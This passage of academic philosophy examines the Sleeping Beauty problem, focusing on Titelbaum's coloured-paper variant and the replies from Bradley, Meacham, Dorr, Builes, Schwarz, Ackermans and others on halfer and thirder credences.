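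But Titelbaum's derivation compares Beauty's credence on Sunday with her credence after she has seen red, not her credences just before and after she looks at the paper. Bradley says in a footnote that he takes no stand on how the Sunday probabilities are related to the later ones. The two sets are compatible, because "I am awake on the red paper day" can have probability 1 given Tails on Sunday while "today is the red paper day" has probability 1/2 given Tails when she wakes. If Titelbaum is right that Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/3 after she sees either colour, and Bradley is right that the colour makes no difference once she is awake, then her credence must have been 1/3 from the moment she woke.

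Titelbaum could still be accused of leaving out part of Beauty's evidence. He would answer with the Proper Expansion Principle. On Sunday Beauty is certain that "today is the red paper day" is false, and after seeing red she is certain that it is true. At each time the claim is therefore equivalent, given her certainties, to a trivially false or trivially true one, so adding it to the model leaves her credence in Heads at 1/3. Anyone who thinks the extra claim should change the answer has to reject the principle. Bradley doesn't examine the principle in either article, but he describes a case in which he thinks Titelbaum's method gives an absurd result.

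Bradley's case comes from quantum mechanics. A physicist measures a particle that might turn out to be "up" or "down". On the many-worlds interpretation, the world splits and each result occurs in one branch, while on a rival theory only one result occurs, by chance. Bradley argues that if Beauty may update on "I see red on some awakening", the physicist may update on "someone sees up in some branch". The many-worlds interpretation guarantees that someone sees up and that someone sees down, while its rival guarantees neither, so every measurement would support many worlds. Even people in ancient times could have found overwhelming evidence for it by thinking of the idea and watching the weather. Wilson agrees that this would be absurd, but thinks that thirders can avoid it because chance decides how the coin lands but not which physical theory is true. According to *Time-Slice Rationality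 and Self-Locating Belief*, Titelbaum argues in *Quitting Certainties* that his framework avoids the result if there were already two observers before the measurement, one for each branch. This makes his rule about evidence depend on a disputed theory of personal identity, which is a serious weakness.

### Bradley's reply to Wilson

Bradley doubts that chance can make the difference Wilson needs. Suppose the experimenters use the stars instead of a coin. On Sunday, Beauty's credence that an odd number of stars will be visible on Monday night is 1/2. If the number is odd, they will wake her only on Monday, and if it is even, on both Monday and Tuesday. Chance plays no part in this (anyone who disagrees can substitute another example), so Wilson's argument for 1/3 doesn't apply. But it is hard to believe that Beauty should reason differently here. The chance of the coin explains why her credence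 starts at 1/2, whereas halfers and thirders disagree about whether anything that happens afterwards should change it. And if Wilson gives the halfer's answer about the stars, then learning that it is Monday should make Beauty more confident that the number will be odd. Bradley thinks this is no better than the result about the coin that Wilson called crazy.

This is a good objection to Wilson, but it doesn't undermine the derivation from the coloured papers. Titelbaum's formula needs only Beauty's Sunday credence in the claim at issue and her credence about the order of the papers. If we put the papers into the story about the stars, the formula gives 1/3 for an odd number. But a thirder who treats the two stories alike can't then use Wilson's solution to the quantum problem.

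Bradley also disputes the step in Elga's argument that sets Beauty's credence in Heads, given that it is Monday, at 1/2. Wilson defends that step by saying that nobody can have special information about a future coin toss without precognition or some other backwards causation. Bradley asks us to imagine an imperfect crystal ball that shows a picture of heads if a coin will land heads and stays blank if it will land tails. Someone who sees the blank ball has learned something, because the absence of a picture is evidence for tails. Likewise, Beauty might have learned that it is Tuesday, which would prove Tails, so learning that it is Monday is evidence for Heads.

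The example is not enough to support Bradley's argument. The crystal ball's display depends on a future toss, so the example is a case of precognition, which Wilson had already set aside. Thirders also accept that learning that it is Monday supports Heads, since their credence in Heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would rise above 1/2 only if it started above 1/3, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

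### Pust on "today"

Pust is hard to place in this dispute. Bradley lists Kai Draper and Pust's 2008 article about betting among the arguments for 1/3. But in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, Ackermans (2025) counts Pust as a double-halfer, based on a 2012 article about conditionalization.

In 2023 Pust defended double-halfers against Titelbaum's variant of the problem, in which the experimenters toss a second fair coin on Tuesday that has no effect on Beauty. If, on waking, her credence that Monday's coin lands heads is 1/2, and she treats the two Tails awakenings as equally likely, then her credence that today's coin lands heads should be 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, as one would expect of a fair coin. As Ackermans reports, Pust accepts that halfers must go above 1/2 but denies that the problem is theirs alone. One can apply the known chances directly to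 today's coin and get 1/2, or apply them to the possible outcomes of the whole experiment and get more than 1/2, and Pust thinks neither inference is clearly better. Ackermans replies that the second inference starts by giving Monday's coin a credence of 1/2, which a thirder has independent reason to reject.

The 2012 article bears more directly on the coloured papers. According to Ackermans, Pust argues there that nobody can conditionalize on a newly acquired claim about "today" or "now". Conditionalizing requires an earlier credence in the claim, and Pust holds that a claim of this kind can be thought only at the time it is about. If that is right, Bradley's Beauty cannot conditionalize on what she learns when she sees the paper, which is that today's paper is red. Titelbaum's Beauty instead conditionalizes on "I am awake on the red paper day", which she could already consider on Sunday.

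Ackermans answers that "today" can refer to a whole day, from midnight to midnight. "Today is Monday" is then the same claim at noon as at 12:05, and someone who knows that the day hasn't changed can conditionalize on it in the ordinary way. That would be enough for Bradley, whose argument concerns only the short time between waking and seeing the paper. It would not work for updating beliefs from Sunday to Monday, because "today" then refers to a different day.

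## Whether the coloured case settles the original one

Titelbaum and Bradley disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be, but each gives the same answer whether or not the coloured papers are used. A halfer could accept 1/3 for the coloured case and keep 1/2 for the original. Titelbaum's derivation would then be sound but wouldn't settle the original problem. Titelbaum regards this as the strongest objection to his argument.

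### A rule that gives both answers

The split view follows from the HT approach, a general rule for changing credences. Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, based the rule on a formal model he had developed with Mark Tuttle. Beauty first rules out every course the whole experiment might take that conflicts with what she has learned, and scales up her credences in the rest proportionally. She then divides her credence in each remaining course among the times in it that might be the present.

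The original experiment can go in two ways, Heads or Tails. Beauty wakes at least once in both, so waking excludes neither, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. She divides the other 1/2 between the two Tails awakenings, Monday and Tuesday. If she then learns that it is Monday, she still can't exclude Tails, so she assigns that whole 1/2 to the Monday Tails awakening. Her credence in Heads is therefore still 1/2, as double-halfers hold.

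When Beauty sees red, she can exclude heads-and-even, so the rule gives Titelbaum's answer of 1/3 for her credence in Heads. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can also exclude tails-and-even, because the red paper would have gone up on Tuesday, and her credence in Heads returns to 1/2. Once she has seen a paper, the HT approach gives the same answers as the thirder at every stage.

Christopher Meacham, in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, independently reached essentially the same rule. Meacham's main reason is that the alternatives have strange consequences. If you give a small credence to the hypothesis that someone keeps building brains in vats whose experiences match yours, Elga's reasoning implies that you should become more confident of it as time passes, even if you learn nothing else. Lewis's reasoning avoids that result, but it implies that you should doubt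 hypotheses on which someone keeps destroying such brains. Meacham's rule has neither consequence, because a change in the number of places you might occupy never alters your credence about what the world is like.

Rachael Briggs's Halfer Rule is a third formulation, which *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* describes as equivalent to the other two. Under this rule, your credence in a claim about the world should equal your prior credence in it given the strongest non-self-locating claim that follows from your evidence. For a Beauty who sees red, that claim is "I am awake on the red paper day".

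### The moment before looking

Suppose Beauty wakes and keeps her eyes closed. Her friend's promise on Sunday gave her no evidence about the coin, and she hasn't yet seen a paper, so her credence in Heads should be whatever it should be in the original problem. She knows she is about to see either red or blue, and not both. On the split view, her credence in Heads will be 1/3 whichever colour she sees. Titelbaum argues that it should therefore be 1/3 before she looks.

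"Today is the red paper day" can't change its truth value while she opens her eyes, so he has her conditionalize on it in the ordinary way. If her credence in Heads is 1/3 after seeing red, it was 1/3 beforehand on the supposition that today's paper is red. The same goes for blue. Let x be her credence, with her eyes closed, that today's paper is red. Then:

P(Heads) = x × 1/3 + (1 − x) × 1/3 = 1/3.

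Bradley uses the same kind of averaging to argue that if Beauty's credence is 1/2 before she looks, it must still be 1/2 afterwards. The split view conflicts with both arguments.

To avoid this, its defender has to deny that Beauty should conditionalize on what she learns about today. The table shows what that denial involves for someone who follows the HT approach and treats the two Tails awakenings as equally likely.

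| Where Beauty might be | Eyes closed | Sees red: HT approach | Sees red: conditionalizing on today's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday, red | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Heads, Monday, blue | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Monday, red | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Monday, blue | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Tuesday, red | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday, blue | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for Heads** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

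While Beauty's eyes are closed, her credence in Heads given that today's paper is red is 1/2. When she then learns that today's paper is red, she adopts 1/3 instead. Under the HT approach, she updates her credence in Heads only on the weaker claim that she sees red paper on some day, and she uses the fact that she sees it today only to work out which day it is.

Titelbaum concedes that someone with a different framework can reject his step. Cian Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, still thinks the result is absurd. If Beauty knows that opening her eyes will justify a lower credence whatever she sees, it is unclear why she should look before lowering it.

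### Overlapping colours

The best reply is that "I see red at some time" and "I see blue at some time" overlap on Tails, just as they did on Sunday. To get the probability of Heads from them, we have to subtract the overlap, which contains no Heads cases:

P(Heads) = (1/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 3/4) − (0 × 1/2) = 1/4 + 1/4 − 0 = 1/2.

So a credence of 1/3 in heads given either colour is consistent with 1/2 overall. Meacham gives this explanation for a similar case. After tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white one on Tuesday, while after heads a second coin toss determines which room she wakes in. Meacham's rule gives heads a credence of 1/2 before she opens her eyes and 1/3 afterwards. This violates Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that if you know what your credence in something will be, you should have that credence now.

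Meacham accepts the violation and points out that thirders also violate Reflection, between Sunday and Monday. On Meacham's rule, Beauty at least changes her mind when she learns something about the world, such as that it isn't a world where the coin landed heads and the room is white. But the thirder's violation is easier to excuse, because Beauty loses track of what day it is between Sunday and Monday. On Meacham's rule the violation happens when she opens her eyes, and she doesn't lose track of anything then.

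Jiaxuan Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, uses the overlap to defend 1/2 in the coloured case itself. Zhang grants that Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/3 given red and 1/3 given blue, but accuses Titelbaum of treating the colours as mutually exclusive. Zhang then puts the probability of red, 3/4, into Bayes's theorem:

1/3 = (1/2 × P(Heads)) / (3/4), so P(Heads) = 1/2.

This is circular, because Zhang worked out the 3/4 by assuming that Heads has probability 1/2. The result is Beauty's credence on Sunday, which nobody disputes. Zhang has already granted that Beauty's credence in Heads after she sees red is 1/3.

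The overlap doesn't undermine Titelbaum's argument about closed eyes either, because that argument uses "today is the red paper day" and "today is the blue paper day", which can't both be true. Zhang also considers giving each colour a probability of 1/2, which fits this reading of the colours, and compares the idea to Bradley's. But a halfer who reads "red" this way should have a credence of 1/2 in Heads given red, not the 1/3 that Zhang granted.

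### Flies and weather

Two awakenings might differ in more than the colour of the paper. A fly might buzz into the room, or an experimenter might cough in the middle of a question. Titelbaum objects that the HT approach makes even these details relevant to Beauty's credence about how the coin landed.

Suppose that some detail has probability p on each awakening, independently of the other. After heads it has one chance to occur. After tails it has two, so the probability that it occurs at least once is 2p − p². On the HT approach, a Beauty who notices it should then have the following credence:

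P(Heads) = p / (p + 2p − p²) = 1/(3 − p).

Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 if the detail is certain to occur, 0.4 if p is 1/2, and about 0.334 if p is 1/100. If a fly has a 1/100 chance of appearing, seeing no fly also lowers her credence, to about 0.498. Her credence therefore falls whether or not she sees the fly, just as it falls whichever colour she sees.

The coloured papers fit a more general version of the formula. Let r be the probability, given Tails, that a detail occurs on one awakening if it occurs on the other. Beauty's credence in Heads is then 1/(3 − r). The same colour never appears twice, so r is 0 and the answer is exactly 1/3. The answer is 1/2 only when the detail is certain to repeat, so that r is 1. A whole morning's experience, down to the shadows on the ceiling and the noise of the traffic, is very unlikely to repeat exactly. The split view therefore gives almost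 1/3 in any realistic experiment, and 1/2 only in a perfectly controlled one.

Dorr makes the same objection with a skylight. Through it, Beauty can see which of n equally likely kinds of weather it is, and the weather on one day is independent of the weather on the other. If she updates on having woken at least once in that weather, her credence in Heads should be n/(3n − 1), which is the formula above with p = 1/n. Dorr was answering Roger White, who challenged thirders with a version in which each attempt to wake Beauty succeeds only with some chance c. In that version, updating on "I wake at least once" gives a credence in Heads of 1/(3 − c). Dorr argues that anyone who reasons this way about failed awakenings should reason the same way about the weather, where the result seems plainly wrong.

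On Dorr's explanation, evidence has a part about the world and a self-locating part. As n grows, the fact that Beauty wakes in this weather at some point becomes stronger evidence for Tails, but her self-locating evidence for Tails weakens to match. The HT approach counts only the evidence about the world.

A defender could accept the formula and reply that a second awakening gives the fly a second chance to appear. This reply has worse consequences outside the laboratory. Dorr cites an objection from Bostrom about two theories that both make the universe so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere. If your evidence is only that someone has your experiences, no observation can support one theory over the other.

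Meacham raises another difficulty for the rule. Suppose you give a credence of 1% to a hypothesis on which brains in vats will between them have every one of 1,000 experiences that you might have in the next second, and the rest to the ordinary hypothesis that you will have just one of those experiences, each equally likely. Whatever you then experience, the rule raises your credence in the vats to about 91%. Meacham replies that the example leaves out strange hypotheses on which the brains' experiences don't match yours, and that people with ordinary opinions would not get this result. Titelbaum's method faces the same problem with the theory that you will have every possible experience, so the difficulty doesn't favour his method over the rule.

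### Two defences from accuracy

David Builes argues for the double-halfer's answer in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*. The argument is based on the view that what you should rationally believe now does not depend directly on what you believe at other times, and that you should treat your past and future selves as you would treat other people.

Builes measures the inaccuracy of a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Let h be Beauty's credence in Heads on waking. After heads, her inaccuracy is (1 − h)². After tails, it is h² on each of two mornings. If she wants the lowest expected total, she should minimize

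1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × 2h²,

and the best value is 1/3. If she instead averages the two Tails mornings, the 2 disappears and the best value is 1/2. Kierland and Monton thought that either aim was reasonable.

Builes breaks the tie by changing the story so that, after tails, the person who wakes on Tuesday is a perfect duplicate of Beauty. Only one of the two Tails awakenings is then hers, so minimizing her own total inaccuracy now gives a credence of 1/2 in heads. But the only relevant change is who the second person is. Builes thinks this should not matter, and it doesn't if inaccuracy is averaged instead. If it did matter, a Beauty who was 50% confident that the person on Tuesday would be her should settle on 5/12, and she could make her credence about the coin more accurate by reading about personal identity.

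Averaging leads to the Halfer Rule, and so to a credence of 1/3 when Beauty sees a coloured paper. Builes can allow her credence to drop as she opens her eyes, because on this view no basic rule of rationality connects beliefs at different times. But on the same view, she should treat her later self as another person. That person will certainly have a credence of 1/3 and will know everything Beauty knows now and more, and one would normally defer to such a person.

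Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, avoids the drop. Schwarz asks which plan Beauty should adopt on Sunday for changing her beliefs, to make them as accurate as possible. After Tails the plan produces beliefs on two mornings, and Schwarz gives each of them half weight. Since the coin is fair, the Heads morning has a weight of 1/2 and each Tails morning has a weight of 1/4, so the best credence in Heads is 1/2. On learning that it is Monday, Beauty should raise it to 2/3, as Lewis said.

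Schwarz nevertheless agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence supports Heads only to degree 1/3, because being awake rules out Heads-and-Tuesday. Schwarz explains that Beauty might lose her memory, and the best plan for someone who might lose her memory can leave her with beliefs that don't match her evidence.

The plan also gives 1/2 in the coloured case, because the Heads morning with red has a weight of 1/4 and the two Tails mornings with red have 1/8 each. Flies make no difference either, for the same reason. Schwarz takes this to answer an "instability challenge" that Briggs raised in 2010. However, the plan requires Beauty to knowingly hold a credence that her evidence doesn't support.

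Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, finds a problem with Schwarz's averaging. The averaging gives 1/2 if the experimenters erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. If they erase it however the coin lands, as in Lewis's version, she also wakes on Wednesday after heads with no memory of Monday. The average then includes that morning, even though Beauty always knows whether it is Wednesday, and the answer becomes 1/3. In Elga's version it is 3/7.

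Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart, which gives 1/2 in all three versions. But with the coloured papers, if Beauty sees the colour the instant she wakes, she can tell the two Tails awakenings apart, so each keeps its full weight and the rule gives 1/3. If she first lies awake with her eyes closed, the rule gives 1/2, and conditionalizing on the colour doesn't change that. It is hard to believe that the right credence depends on how quickly she opens her eyes.

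### Dreams and other altered versions

Titelbaum's argument is one of several that change the story and then apply the new story's answer to the original. In a 2002 example from Dorr, the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but after heads they use a weaker drug, so that on Tuesday her memory of Monday returns after a minute. When no memory returns, she rules out Heads-and-Tuesday, and her credence in Heads falls to 1/3. Bradley objected that this Beauty could have discovered that she was in Heads-and-Tuesday, while the original Beauty never could.

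Ackermans thinks such objections may succeed against Dorr, and that Titelbaum's argument is more vulnerable to them than the version in which Beauty has lucid dreams. Nothing in the original story rules out dreams, and a dreaming Beauty still can't discover that she is in Heads-and-Tuesday, because nobody wakes her then. Ackermans adds the principle that if someone's relevant evidence is the same in two situations, the same credences are permissible in both. Remembering a dream that she would have had anyway gives Beauty no evidence about the coin, so she should have the same credence whether or not she dreamt.

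The dream argument is aimed at Lewisian halfers, and someone who follows the Halfer Rule can resist it. Waking from the dream doesn't exclude Heads, so they move their credence in Heads-and-Tuesday to Heads-and-Monday, and their credence in Heads stays at 1/2. Ackermans replies with another example, in which you have no idea which day in June it is and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, you will be killed in five seconds unless it is the first of June. If you survive, you should be nearly certain that the coin landed tails, but Ackermans says that the Halfer Rule gives a credence of 1/2 to the coin having landed heads and the day being the first of June.

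Meacham replies that a toss on the first of June and a toss on the tenth belong to different courses of events, so surviving excludes 29 of the 30 Heads cases and none of the Tails cases. The rule then gives heads a credence of 1/31, as it should. The example would work only if the same course of events contained many moments that you couldn't tell apart, and it would then be as controversial as Sleeping Beauty.

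Ackermans's principle does not let us infer 1/3 in the original problem directly from 1/3 in the coloured one, because a Beauty who has seen red has evidence about the world that the original Beauty lacks. But while her eyes are closed, her relevant evidence is the same as in the original problem, so her credence should be the same too. The remaining dispute is whether she may change that credence when she opens her eyes, given that she already knows either colour would change it in the same way.
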